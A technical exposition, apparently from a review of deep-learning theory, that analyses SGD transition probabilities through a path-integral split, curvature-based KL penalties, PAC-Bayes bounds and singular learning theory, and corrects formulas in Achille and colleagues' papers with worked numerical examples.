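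Delarue, Koehl and Orland (2016), in *Conditioned Langevin Dynamics enables efficient sampling of transition paths*, illustrate this trade-off with the potential ¼(x² + y² − 1)², which has a circular valley around a central hill. They generated 100 approximate random paths between opposite points of the valley, with a temperature of 0.1 and a duration of 7. Of these, 30 went round one side, 40 went round the other, and 30 went straight over the hill. All 100 have the same static part because they share their end points. In a second landscape with several minima, short paths went straight through a high barrier, while long ones followed the valley.

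When the noise is weak, paths close to the most likely one contribute nearly all of the transition probability. The saddle-point approximation uses this to replace the path integral with an ordinary formula. It treats paths near the most likely path w̄ in the same way as Laplace's approximation treats points near a minimum:

p ≈ exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w_0)]/2D) · exp(−S(w̄)/2D) / √det F.

Here S(w̄) is the integral of ½|ẇ|² + V along the path, and F measures how quickly the path weight falls when the path is bent slightly. If several well-separated paths are each locally the most likely, their contributions add. *Most probable path and invariant sets in noise-induced transition to turbulence* (2026) uses the same weak-noise argument to study how a smooth flow becomes turbulent. Achille and colleagues use this argument to bring curvature into the static part, which gives them their KL term.

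One known limit of the approximation is that the most likely path is smooth, unlike any path that actually occurs, so the choice between the two forms of the action matters here. Adib argues that the form with the curvature term is better because it accounts for how many random paths lie close to the smooth one. Temperature also limits the approximation. Autieri and colleagues simulated a particle that had to pass a hump on its way into a funnel. At 50 K the paths formed two separate bundles, one on each side of the hump, but at 300 K the bundles merged and no longer represented distinct routes.

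The formula also breaks down when t is long compared with the timescale of local motion and the path must cross a barrier. The crossing can then happen at almost any moment, so there is a family of equally good paths and the factor 1/√det F becomes infinite. Autieri and colleagues correct the formula by integrating over the moment of crossing, which makes the probability grow in proportion to t.

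### A check on a quadratic loss

For one weight with U = ½hw², the transition density is known exactly. It is a Gaussian with mean w_0 e^{−ht} and variance (D/h)(1 − e^{−2ht}). Dividing it by the static part exp(−h(w_f² − w_0²)/4D) leaves

R = √(h / (2πD(1 − e^{−2ht}))) · exp(−(h/4D)[(w_0² + w_f²) coth(ht) − 2w_0w_f / sinh(ht)]).

Here V = ½h²w² − Dh, which is the potential of a harmonic oscillator plus a constant. Its path integral is a standard result in quantum mechanics and equals the expression above, so the split is correct in this case.

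The constant −Dh contributes a factor e^{ht/2}. Without this factor, the total probability over all positions would be e^{−ht/2} instead of 1. At ht = 10, that is less than 1%. The factor is the same for every path, so in this special case it does not affect which path is most likely.

With h = 1 and D = 0.01, the density at the minimum w_f = 0 develops as follows for two starting points.

| Start w_0 | Time t | Static part | Dynamic part | Density at the minimum |
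|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.58 | 1.57 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.15 | 3.14 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.72 | 1.47 | 3.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 54.6 | 0.00087 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 54.6 | 0.022 | 1.23 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 54.6 | 0.073 | 3.99 |

The static part is 20 times larger for the start at 0.4 than for the start at 0.2, because the loss falls further from 0.4. Yet at t = 0.5 the density at the minimum is about 33 times lower for the start at 0.4. Most runs from 0.4 haven't reached the minimum by then, and only the dynamic part accounts for that.

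### Why the exponent has 2D

The stationary density is proportional to exp(−U/D), but the exponent of the static part has 2D in the denominator. The dynamic part supplies the other half of the stationary density's exponent.

To see how, write the density of runs as Q = exp(−U/2D)·ψ. The Fokker–Planck equation then becomes

∂ψ/∂t = D∇²ψ − (V/2D)ψ.

The function ψ₀ = exp(−U/2D) makes the right-hand side zero, so it does not change with time. Every other component of ψ decays exponentially, as Autieri and colleagues explain in their proof of the long-time limit. If the stationary distribution exists, the dynamic part therefore approaches

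R → exp(−[U(w_f) + U(w_0)]/2D) / Z,

where Z is the constant that normalises the stationary density. Multiplying by the static part gives

exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w_0)]/2D) · exp(−[U(w_f) + U(w_0)]/2D) / Z = exp(−U(w_f)/D) / Z.

The two terms in U(w_0) cancel, and the two halves of U(w_f) add up to the full exponent. In the table, both starting points give 3.99 at t = 5, which is the stationary density √(h/2πD).

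The equal division between the two factors reflects a symmetry. Reversing a path changes neither |ẇ|² nor V, so R is the same in both directions and, in the long run, must depend on the two end points in the same way. The transition probabilities in the two directions therefore differ only through the static part.

Treating the static part alone as a distribution over end points is equivalent to doubling the temperature. In the earlier example of two minima whose losses differ by 0.02, with D = 0.01, the probability density at the lower minimum would be 2.7 times that at the higher one, whereas the correct stationary ratio is 7.4.

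At very short times the dynamic part is close to free diffusion. The most likely end point is then the one that minimises

U(w_f) + |w_f − w_0|²/(2t),

which is a gradient step of length t on U. This agrees with the picture of SGD as a local algorithm that trades progress against distance. But the quantity it lowers is the loss plus weight decay, and the exact split has no entropy or curvature penalty in its static part.

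### Barriers

Suppose a run starts at the bottom of one valley, A, and must cross a ridge to reach the bottom of another, B. The static part depends on U only at A and B, so it has the same value however high the ridge is, or if there is no ridge. Any effect of the ridge on the transition probability must come from the dynamic part.

At low temperature the most likely path shows how large this effect is. It climbs to the ridge with velocity +∇U, the exact reverse of gradient descent, and then descends on the other side with velocity −∇U. On both stretches |ẇ| = |∇U|, so ½|ẇ|² + ½|∇U|² = |∇U|². Integrated over time, this is the total height climbed plus the total height descended. The dynamic part therefore contributes exp(−(climb + descent)/2D). The static part is exp(−(climb − descent)/2D), because U(B) − U(A) is the climb minus the descent. Their product is

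exp(−climb/D).

This is the exponential factor in Kramers' formula for escape times. The descent, and with it the depth of the destination, has cancelled out.

With D = 0.01 and a ridge 0.05 above A, the product is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. If B lies 0.02 below A, the static part is 2.7 and the dynamic factor is 0.0025. If B lies 0.02 above A, the static part is 0.37 and the dynamic factor is 0.018. The static part is seven times larger for the deeper valley, but the run is no more likely to cross into it. The calculation leaves out slower-varying factors, such as the shapes of the valleys and of the pass between them. It also applies only until runs begin to cross back in large numbers. After that, the depth of B matters because it controls how often runs return.

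Delarue and colleagues note that the waiting time before a crossing grows exponentially with the height of the ridge, while the duration of the crossing itself grows only logarithmically. A run therefore spends most of its time near A, in failed attempts to cross.

In fine-tuning, a favourable static part is therefore weak evidence that SGD will find a solution. Achille and colleagues accept this in principle, saying that without probable paths, transfer fails however large the drop in static potential. Their example of a network trained on blurred images fits this description, although the split itself doesn't establish that a ridge is the cause.

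### Does the static part limit the probability?

The 2018 paper goes further and says that the transition probability is "upper-bounded by a static part", which the dynamic part can only reduce. The paper states this after replacing U with a measure of complexity, but the claim can be tested on the exact split, where it would require R never to exceed one.

The quadratic example contradicts this claim. For the start at 0.2, the static part is 2.72 and the density reaches 3.99. The static part is also a pure number, whereas a density depends on the units of the weights, so a meaningful comparison needs a reference density.

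Free diffusion is a natural choice. Delarue and colleagues write the dynamic part as the free-diffusion density multiplied by the average of exp(−(1/2D)∫V ds) over freely diffusing paths between the same two points. If V were positive everywhere, this average would be below one, and the static part times the free-diffusion density would be a valid upper bound. But V is negative at every minimum with positive total curvature. For a run that starts at the bottom of a quadratic basin and is there again after time t, the average is

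√(2ht / (1 − e^{−2ht}))

for each direction. At ht = 5 this is about 3.2. With 100 such directions the dynamic part exceeds free diffusion by a factor of about 10⁵⁰. The reason is simple: the gradient keeps bringing the run back, and free diffusion does not.

A related bound does hold. Because R is symmetric and the sum over paths can be cut at the halfway time, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

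p(w_f, t | w_0) ≤ exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w_0)]/2D) · √[p(w_0, t | w_0) · p(w_f, t | w_f)].

The two densities under the root give the probability density of returning to each end point after time t. They depend on the surrounding landscape and on t, so the bound is no longer purely static.

Even if the claim were true, the static part would be a weak upper limit on the transition probability in ordinary training. Training lowers the loss, which makes the static part larger than one, and an upper limit above one on a probability excludes nothing. For example, if the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.1 at D = 0.001, the static part is e²⁹⁵.

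What the static part does determine exactly is the ratio between a transition and its reverse. Since R is the same in both directions,

p(w_f, t | w_0) / p(w_0, t | w_f) = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w_0)]/D)

for every duration t. This might seem to explain why moving from a hard task to an easy one is simpler than the opposite, but it does not apply to that comparison. Both transitions in the ratio use the same loss. When an engineer fine-tunes a network from task 1 to task 2, U is the loss on task 2 throughout, and for the opposite transfer it is the loss on task 1. The ratio therefore describes a run that goes back uphill on a single task, which is a different event.

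### The formula with L in place of V

In their 2019 preprint, Achille and colleagues attribute a different formula to the 2018 paper. It has the training loss L in the dynamic part where the derivation has V. The 2021 journal version still has L:

static part: exp(−(1/2T) Δ(L + β KL)); dynamic part: ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫ (½|u̇|² + L(u)) dt) du.

Here Δ means the value at the end minus the value at the start, u is the position along the path, and T is again the temperature. The 2018 derivation has the same D in both exponents, so T and D must be equal for the formulas to match. The journal version presents the formula as a first approximation and does not derive the change from V to L.

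Replacing V with L is not justified. Adding a constant c to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged, so it has no effect on SGD, and V also stays the same. But if L replaces V, adding c multiplies the dynamic part by exp(−ct/2D), which changes the supposed probability of every transition.

The formula with L makes a related error on a plateau with high loss. The gradient and curvature there are close to zero, so V is also close to zero, and runs can stay for a long time. But the formula with L makes any path across the plateau less probable the longer it stays there.

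On the quadratic loss L = ½hw², replacing V with L changes the relaxation rate from h to √h. With curvature h = 100, the weight would approach the minimum at a rate of 10 instead of 100. The dependence on the starting point would also not cancel at long times unless h = 1. Even then, the total probability would shrink as e^{−t/2}, because the formula has no curvature term.

L is a reasonable stand-in for V in one case, near a minimum with the same curvature h in every direction. There, ½|∇L|² equals h times the loss above the minimum. Without weight decay, V is then a multiple of that loss plus a constant, so paths through higher loss have less weight. The curvatures of a real network differ widely between directions, so this does not justify the general formula.

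The journal version describes the dynamic part as minimising the distance travelled in the given time. This is accurate for very short steps, where ½|ẇ|² outweighs V. Over longer times, it leaves out the gradient and curvature terms in V, including the penalty for crossing a ridge. Restoring V would correct the dynamic part, but the KL term in the static part would still depend on a separate approximation for paths near the most likely one.

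## How curvature becomes a KL penalty

The static part of the exact split of the transition probability contains only the regularised loss at the two end points. A curvature term appears when a run is described by its position along a valley instead of by every weight. Achille and colleagues (2018) take this step, then identify the curvature term with the KL cost of describing the weights. Both steps hold under certain conditions, but several of the printed formulas need correcting.

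### Averaging over the fast directions

Let u be the position along the floor of a valley, and let v be the displacements from the floor in all the other directions. Near the floor,

U(u, v) = a(u) + ½ vᵀb(u)v,

where a(u) is the height of the floor and the matrix b(u) holds the curvatures across the valley. Under uniform noise, the position along the valley follows

du = −[a′(u) + ½ vᵀb′(u)v] dt + √(2D) dW.

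The b′ term arises because, once noise has pushed a run off the valley floor, the run can lower its loss by moving to where the valley is wider.

Suppose that v settles much faster than u moves. At each u, v then has a Gaussian distribution with covariance D·b(u)⁻¹, and the b′ term averages

½ tr(b′ · Db⁻¹) = (D/2) · d/du log|b(u)|.

On average, u therefore descends on the effective potential

U_eff(u) = a(u) + (D/2) log|b(u)|.

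The expected step at any point still has no complexity term. The log-determinant comes from averaging many ordinary gradient steps on the valley walls.

Integrating the stationary density exp(−U/D) over v gives the same potential. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (Liu and Hu, 2025) derives it this way for a valley with one fast direction. *Multiscale Gentlest Ascent Dynamics for Saddle Point in Effective Dynamics* (2016) gives a general formula for valleys of other shapes. In the present notation, the formula is U_eff(u) = −D log ∫ exp(−U(u, v)/D) dv.

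The curvature term can outweigh the slope of the valley floor. Suppose there is one fast direction, and its curvature grows tenfold for each unit of length down the valley while the floor falls by 0.01. At D = 0.01 the curvature term pushes uphill with a force of 0.0115, which exceeds the slope, so the run drifts uphill on average. At D = 0.005 the force is half as large and the run moves down the valley. Liu, Liu and colleagues call the uphill case entropic trapping in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025).

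Since u behaves like a single weight with loss U_eff, the path-integral split also applies to u. The static part becomes exp(−[U_eff(u_f) − U_eff(u_0)]/2D), and U_eff replaces U in the dynamic part.

### When the average is valid

The stationary density of u is exact for any valley of this quadratic form, however fast or slow the motion across it. Statements about finite training time also require the relaxation time across the valley, about 1/b in the flattest of the fast directions, to be much shorter than the time over which u changes appreciably. The curvatures b must also be positive and vary slowly along the valley. Achille and colleagues write the slow-variation condition as b″ ≪ b²/D and assume a single dominant path along a coordinate axis. A bend in the valley would add terms.

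Real networks probably have no clean gap between fast and slow directions. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and found that its final loss rose linearly with the final learning rate. In their theory every fast direction adds the same amount to the loss, whatever its curvature, so they used the slope to estimate that there were about 5 million fast directions, or 4% of the total. The estimate is rough, because they trained with the Adam optimiser but modelled it as a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient.

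Liu and colleagues also looked for the force directly. If only the slope of the valley floor matters, two runs with the same sum of learning rates should, in continuous time, travel equally far along the valley. They compared stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, all with the same final rate. The loss curves nearly coincided, with slightly lower losses for the smaller rates. They infer that the valley narrows slightly and that the force is close to zero early in training, though they expect it could grow later.

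The noise must also be uniform. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) takes the same kind of average with noise that depends on the Hessian. Valleys with different curvatures then have different effective temperatures, and the correction to the loss changes.

### The sign and the coefficient

The 2018 paper prints the effective potential both as U + D log|ℋU| and as U − D log|ℋU|, where ℋU is the Hessian of U. The direct average gives a plus sign and a coefficient of D/2. In the example of a sharp minimum with loss 0 and curvature 100 and a flat one with loss 0.02 and curvature 1, the three versions lead to very different stationary distributions at D = 0.01:

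| Curvature term | Share of runs in the flat basin |
|---|---|
| + (D/2) log of the curvature | 57% |
| + D log of the curvature | 93% |
| − D log of the curvature | 0.1% |

Only the first agrees with the basin masses from Laplace's approximation.

The errors come from the treatment of the fast directions. In the path weight, motion along the valley and motion across it are coupled through terms in b′ and b″. Achille and colleagues drop these terms on the grounds that b varies slowly. But one of them is (u̇ + a′)(vᵀb′v)/4D, and averaging it over v gives

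¼ (u̇ + a′) · d/du log|b(u)|.

The part with u̇ integrates to ¼[log|b(u_f)| − log|b(u_0)|], which is the curvature term in the corrected static part. If the curvature varies more slowly, the term is smaller at each moment but acts for longer, so its total depends only on the end points. Without the coupling terms, the probabilities of all paths across the valley add up to one whichever path is taken along it, and curvature has no effect on u.

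The paper still obtains a curvature term because it requires v to be zero at the end. The equilibrium density at v = 0 is proportional to |b|^(1/2), which is larger in a sharp valley because runs are more concentrated there. Written with 2D in the exponent, this factor corresponds to −D log|b|. The paper instead prints the inverse, |b|^(−1/2), which corresponds to +D log|b|. This is the correct curvature factor for the stationary distribution of u, but only its square root belongs in the static part, and the rest comes from the dynamic part. Putting the whole factor in the static part doubles the coefficient.

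A smaller discrepancy is that averaging over v gives the determinant of b, which omits the curvature along the valley, while the paper uses the whole Hessian. The whole Hessian is appropriate for the total probability of a basin, which also requires integrating over u. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille and colleagues use the potential L + (T/2) log|F|, where F is the Fisher information and T the temperature. The log term here has the correct sign and coefficient.

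### The cost of describing the weights

The link to KL comes from a separate calculation about codes. Take a Gaussian prior P with mean zero and variance λ² in each of the k weights, and describe a minimum w* with a Gaussian Q centred on it, with covariance Σ. If the loss is quadratic over the width of Q, its average is L(w*) + ½ tr(HΣ), and

KL(Q‖P) = ½[|w*|²/λ² + tr(Σ)/λ² + k log λ² − log|Σ| − k].

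A wider Q raises the average loss but lowers the cost −log|Σ| of specifying the weights precisely. To find the best compromise, differentiate E_Q[L] + β KL(Q‖P) with respect to Σ. The derivative is ½[H + (β/λ²)I − βΣ⁻¹], which is zero at

Σ* = β(H + (β/λ²)I)⁻¹.

With this covariance, the two trace terms add up to βk/2 and cancel the last term of the KL divergence. The remaining cost is

C_β(w*) = L(w*) + (β/2)[|w*|²/λ² + log|(λ²/β)H + I|].

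Now set β = D and λ² = D/γ, the values for which the stationary distribution minimises loss plus KL. The cost becomes

L + (γ/2)|w*|² + (D/2) log|H + γI| + constant,

which is the regularised loss plus the curvature term with the coefficient D/2. The KL penalty of the 2018 paper is therefore real under uniform noise, once the coefficient is right.

In the two-minimum example with D = γ = 0.01, the prior variance is 1. Suppose the weights at the two minima have the same length, so the |w*|² terms are equal.

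| | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation of the best Q | 0.010 | 0.0995 |
| Log term | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Sum of loss and log term | 0.046 | 0.043 |

The flat minimum's sum is lower by 0.003, so it gets exp(0.003/0.01) ≈ 1.35 times as many runs as the sharp one, which is the same 57% as before. The log term also includes the rise in average loss from using an imprecise weight, but this is about 0.005 at both minima. Nearly all the difference between the log terms therefore comes from the KL divergence, which is 2.3 nats larger for the sharp minimum.

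### Errors in the printed relations

The proof in Achille and colleagues' 2019 paper on the complexity of learning tasks gives the correct Σ*. The 2018 paper has (β/2)(H + (β/2λ²)I)⁻¹ instead. The appendix to *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* writes the rise in average loss as tr(HΣ), without the ½, which can produce this extra factor of 2. The KL formula in the 2018 paper also has +log|Σ| where the sign should be negative. With a plus sign, narrowing Q would carry no penalty, so the best Q would be infinitely narrow.

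These slips affect the relation between β and the training settings. The correct relation, β = λ²γ, gives 0.01 in the example. The 2018 paper has β = 2λ²γ, which gives 0.02. Combined with that paper's other formulas, this makes the log terms agree but gives a weight-decay term of γ|w|² instead of (γ/2)|w|². The 2019 relation has an extra factor of 2T and gives 0.0002 if T = D. These slips don't reverse the preference for flat minima, but anyone who used the printed relations to predict β would get the wrong number.

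### Fisher information in place of the Hessian

The Gaussian calculation assumes a minimum. Elsewhere the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and under the quadratic approximation, the loss then falls without limit as Q widens in the corresponding directions. To avoid this, the 2018 paper multiplies only the positive eigenvalues in the effective potential. This makes the potential jump, because an eigenvalue's logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the eigenvalue approaches zero, then disappears from the sum when the eigenvalue turns negative.

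The Fisher information has no negative eigenvalues. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* writes the Hessian as the Fisher information plus a second term, in which the slope of each example's loss with respect to the network's outputs multiplies the curvature of those outputs. Once the network predicts nearly all training examples correctly, these slopes are close to zero, so the Hessian and the Fisher information are nearly equal.

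Early in training the slopes are large, so the two matrices can differ substantially. The Fisher information still measures how precisely one must store the weights to preserve the network's predictions. But the force along a valley depends on the Hessian, so a potential that uses the Fisher information instead may not describe the motion of SGD at that stage. The Fisher information also depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, because it is defined using labels sampled from the network's own predictions.

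### SGD as a local minimiser

The 2019 paper defines an ε-local algorithm as one that moves at each step to the Q with the lowest E_Q[L] + β KL(Q‖P) within a distance ε of the current Q. For Gaussian Q, this distance can be the ordinary one between the means and covariances. As ε shrinks to zero, the algorithm becomes gradient descent on E_Q[L] + β KL(Q‖P).

Achille and colleagues infer from the static part that SGD is a noisy version of this algorithm. Averaging over the fast directions supports this more directly. The mean of Q moves along the valley, its covariance adjusts to the local curvature, and u drifts downhill on average on loss plus KL, apart from a small contribution from the curvature along the valley. The minimisation is local because the drift depends only on the slope of U_eff at the current position, not on whether a better valley lies beyond a ridge.

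A run also moves randomly along u. With one fast direction, the drift due to curvature exceeds the typical random displacement only after u has moved far enough for the curvature to fall by a factor of about 55. Lowering the temperature does not change this, because it weakens both the drift and the random motion. With 1,000 fast directions that flatten together, the drift is 1,000 times stronger, and it exceeds the random displacement once each curvature has fallen by 0.4%. The claim can therefore hold for single runs of real networks only if many directions change together.

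### Lowering the learning rate

Achille and colleagues use the term "annealing" for gradually lowering the learning rate, and β with it. On their account, a network first learns structure that many examples share, because this reduces the loss a lot for each nat of information, and then learns more detailed information as β falls.

Annealing provably reaches a global minimum under certain conditions. If β falls in stages, and every best Q at one stage has a best Q within distance ε at the next, then an ε-local algorithm that starts from a best Q and takes one step after each reduction ends at a best Q for the final β. Finding a best Q to start from is easy in principle, because for very large β it is close to the prior.

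The two-minimum example violates the condition. When D falls below 0.0087, the value at which the two basins hold equal mass, the best Q jumps from the flat basin to the sharp one, but an algorithm that takes small steps stays in the flat basin. It then fails to minimise the final cost, although the flat minimum may still have the lower test error.

The result also concerns an idealised algorithm that makes the best move at each step. In SGD, Q can follow the falling β only if the fast directions stay in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues calculate that after a sudden drop to a lower learning rate η, the excess loss in a direction with curvature h decays at a rate of 2hη per step, so flatter directions take longer to adjust. In their GPT-2 runs, the final loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005 and higher at smaller values, which they attribute to cooling too fast for equilibrium.

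### What a low cost implies for test error

The sum of loss and KL appears in a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits the test error of weights drawn at random from Q. Assume that N training examples come independently from the same source as the test data, and that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Fix P, δ and a β above 1/(2N) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test loss over Q is at most

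(E_Q[L] + β KL(Q‖P) + β ln(1/δ)) / (1 − 1/(2βN)).

For N = 50,000, β = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.31 when the average training loss is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 200 nats. Halving the KL divergence lowers the limit to 0.21. At β = 1/N, the weight from message-length theory, the denominator is ½, so the limit is at least twice the training loss.

The theorem applies to any Q, however one finds it. If SGD lowers the sum, it lowers this limit, but a high limit does not imply a high test error. The limit is often useless for large networks. A million weights at one nat each would add 1,000 to it, and describing them would take a million nats, while the labels for 50,000 examples in ten classes take only about 115,000. In a simulated problem with a single weight, Achille and colleagues found that the Gaussian code needed 4,000 to 5,000 nats, although the weight carried only about 4 nats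 of information about the data. They also cite Dziugaite and Roy, who obtained a useful limit for a neural network by choosing Gaussian distributions more carefully.

The Q in this theorem is again a choice of code, so a network trained without noise would have one too. Achille and colleagues compare choosing Q to choosing a unit of measurement, whereas the noise of SGD is largely outside the engineer's control. Under uniform noise, however, the best Q matches SGD's own distribution near a minimum. With β = D and λ² = D/γ, its covariance is Σ* = D(H + γI)⁻¹, which is also the covariance of SGD runs that have settled there. With other noise, the runs have a different covariance, but the KL penalty for the minimum stays the same.

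### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh and colleagues object that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number α and divide those of the next by α without changing any output. This changes the curvature but not the test error. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. They also prove that every minimum with non-zero layers lies in a region of infinite volume where the loss is almost constant, so volume cannot distinguish between minima either.

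In a network with two positive weights and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the curvature across the valley is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. The second point would therefore look much worse if judged by curvature alone.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) answers that rescaling the weights without also rescaling the weight decay changes the model. When both are rescaled, the ratio of curvature to weight decay stays the same, and so does the log term in the cost, which depends on that ratio. Dinh and colleagues themselves note that flatness depends on the choice of coordinates but KL divergence does not.

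If the prior stays fixed, the two points have different KL penalties, as they should. With D = γ = 0.01, the log terms are 0.027 and 0.046, but the weight-decay terms are 0.01 and 0.50. The prior penalises the unbalanced weights more, and weight decay pushes a run towards the balanced ones. We can then define the complexity of a function as the lowest penalty among all the weights that produce it, and rescaling the weights cannot change this minimum. The prior also gives the infinite flat regions a finite probability.

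This reply needs a prior of finite width, so the objection stands without weight decay. Attempts to repair flatness measures directly have not settled it. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), measures unaffected by one kind of rescaling can still change under others, such as rescaling neuron by neuron. But the objection concerns the link between flatness and test error. SGD's preference among networks that compute the same function can still depend on their scale, because SGD takes its steps in the actual weights.

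### Minima with no curvature

The log-determinant fails at a minimum where the curvature is zero. For a single weight with loss w⁴, it is minus infinity, and Laplace's approximation predicts an infinite basin mass. The true mass is

∫ exp(−w⁴/D) dw ≈ 1.81 · D^(1/4).

A quadratic minimum with curvature 1 has mass √(2πD), which shrinks faster than the quartic basin's mass as D falls. At D = 0.01 the quartic basin holds 2.3 times as much mass as the quadratic one, and at D = 0.000001 it holds 23 times as much. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the degenerate minimum more strongly when the two have the same loss. Weight decay makes the log-determinant finite, but with D = γ = 0.01, Laplace's approximation still overestimates the quartic basin's mass by a factor of more than four.

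Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the log-determinant with a number that remains meaningful at such minima. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region near w* where the loss is within ε of its minimum falls as ε^r, apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent r is the local learning coefficient, usually written as λ, but here λ denotes the width of the prior. A quadratic minimum in k dimensions has r = k/2, and the minimum of w⁴ has r = 1/4. The basin mass is proportional to D^r exp(−L/D), so at low temperature the complexity penalty is about rD log(1/D).

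Using the coefficient r also answers part of the rescaling objection. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof that r does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. But r determines only how fast the mass shrinks. The constant in front of D^r still matters at any fixed temperature, and at an ordinary minimum it depends on the curvature.

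The theory is exact for Bayesian learning. The posterior corresponds to D = 1/N, so its temperature falls as the number of examples grows. According to the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026), the posterior then concentrates on the solutions with the smallest coefficient among those that fit the truth exactly, but the theory does not apply directly to SGD.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to close this gap. They compare late training to diffusion through a porous material, because the weights in their experiments moved more slowly than ordinary diffusion would predict. They derive an effective diffusion coefficient from r and a second number that describes how much of the low-loss region SGD can reach. Within a region where this coefficient is constant, the stationary distribution is the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature. This result requires large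 batches and is not enough by itself to compare regions with different values of r.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a derivation closer to the average over fast directions. One of its examples is the loss u^(2p)v^(2q), with p and q positive integers, which is zero along both axes. For a run on the u-axis, averaging over v gives the effective potential D(p/q) log|u|, so the pull towards u = 0 grows without limit as the run approaches it. If p is larger than q, the run reaches the other axis, where the valley is flatter, and stays there. More generally, Larsson's analysis suggests that SGD with uniform noise moves through solutions with the same loss towards smaller r, as far as a continuous path of such solutions allows.

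The result describes the zero-temperature limit. For u⁴v² at D = 0.01, relaxation across the valley becomes as slow as motion along it at about u = 0.4, so the average is unreliable closer to u = 0. Larsson identifies the likely limiting process but does not prove that SGD converges to it. He also assumes that the loss equals its power series near every point, which excludes rectified linear units. The theory can include weight decay as an extra pull towards zero, but the method does not extend directly to noise whose covariance follows the Hessian.

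## The stationary distribution under the noise that SGD has

In real training the covariance C(w) of the single-example gradients differs between directions and changes with the weights. The continuous-time equation then reads

dw = −∇U dt + √(2G(w)) dW, with G(w) = ηC(w)/(2B),

where the matrix G replaces the single temperature D. Uniform noise is the special case G = D·I. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), Huang and Deng point out that, under such noise, training need not have a Gibbs distribution at all. Whether some form of loss plus complexity survives depends on how G relates to the loss.

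### A potential in place of the loss

With one weight the stationary distribution still has a simple formula. The flux is zero when U′Q + (GQ)′ = 0, and the solution is

Q_∞(w) ∝ (1/G(w)) · exp(−∫ U′(w)/G(w) dw).

A slope in the loss affects the stationary density less where the noise is strong. The factor 1/G also lowers the density there, because strong noise soon moves a run elsewhere.

For any number of weights, Chaudhari and Soatto define a potential from the stationary distribution itself:

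Φ(w) = −τ log Q_∞(w), with τ = η/(2B).

The same algebra as for uniform noise then gives

E_Q[Φ] − τ·S(Q) = τ·KL(Q‖Q_∞) + constant,

and they prove that this quantity falls throughout training. So a free energy with a uniform prior survives, but with Φ in place of the loss. On its own this is a weak statement. Every process with a stationary density has such a Φ, and KL(Q‖Q_∞) falls for all of them. The content of the claim lies in how closely Φ resembles the loss.

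Under uniform noise the two agree up to a constant factor. Chaudhari and Soatto say that they agree only then, which is nearly right. With one weight, adding a constant to the product GQ_∞ leaves the zero-flux equation unchanged, so other noise can give the same Φ, but it would have to be tuned to the temperature. They also say that Φ depends only on the data and the architecture. The formula for one weight gives

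Φ = ∫ U′/C dw + τ log C,

and the second term grows with the learning rate. Their statement therefore holds only where the noise does not change with the weights.

With several weights, the flux can be nonzero in the steady state, because probability can circulate in closed loops while its density stays constant. Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary flux as Q_∞·j and assume that the velocity j has zero divergence, ∇·j = 0. The flow then follows the contours of Φ, and they conclude that the most likely trajectories of SGD are closed loops. They also use the assumption to prove that the free energy falls, but it isn't needed there, because ∇·(Q_∞ j) = 0 in any steady state and this is enough to remove the circulation from the derivative of the KL divergence.

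Their main example is a potential with two wells,

Φ = (x² − 1)²/4 + y²/2,

which has minima at (±1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. They keep the noise uniform, with temperature 1, and add a rotating force of adjustable strength to −∇Φ. A moderate force slightly shifts the points where the total force vanishes. With a strong one, they report, runs settle into loops around the saddle. But they built the force so that the stationary density is exp(−Φ) at every strength, which makes the density at the saddle 78% of that at the minima. The rotation changes how runs move, not how much time they spend at each place. The example is also some way from SGD, because a rotating force is not the gradient of any loss. It even violates the assumption, since the divergence of j is proportional to xy(2 − x²).

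In the same paper, Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise covariance in small networks of about 20,000 weights, trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR. Its rank was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. Its eigenvalues were almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, though its eigenvectors may have changed. To look for loops, they trained a smaller network for 100,000 passes through the data and found slow periodic components and correlations over very long times. This is indirect evidence of loops, because a weight with curvature h stays correlated with its past for a time of about 1/h even without circulation, and networks have many directions with tiny h.

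### The covariance near a minimum

Near a minimum with constant noise, the runs have a Gaussian distribution, and the covariance equation of Mandt and colleagues reads, in terms of G,

HΣ + ΣH = 2G,

where H includes any weight decay. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues hᵢ, the solution is Σᵢⱼ = 2Gᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ). For uniform noise this is D·H⁻¹.

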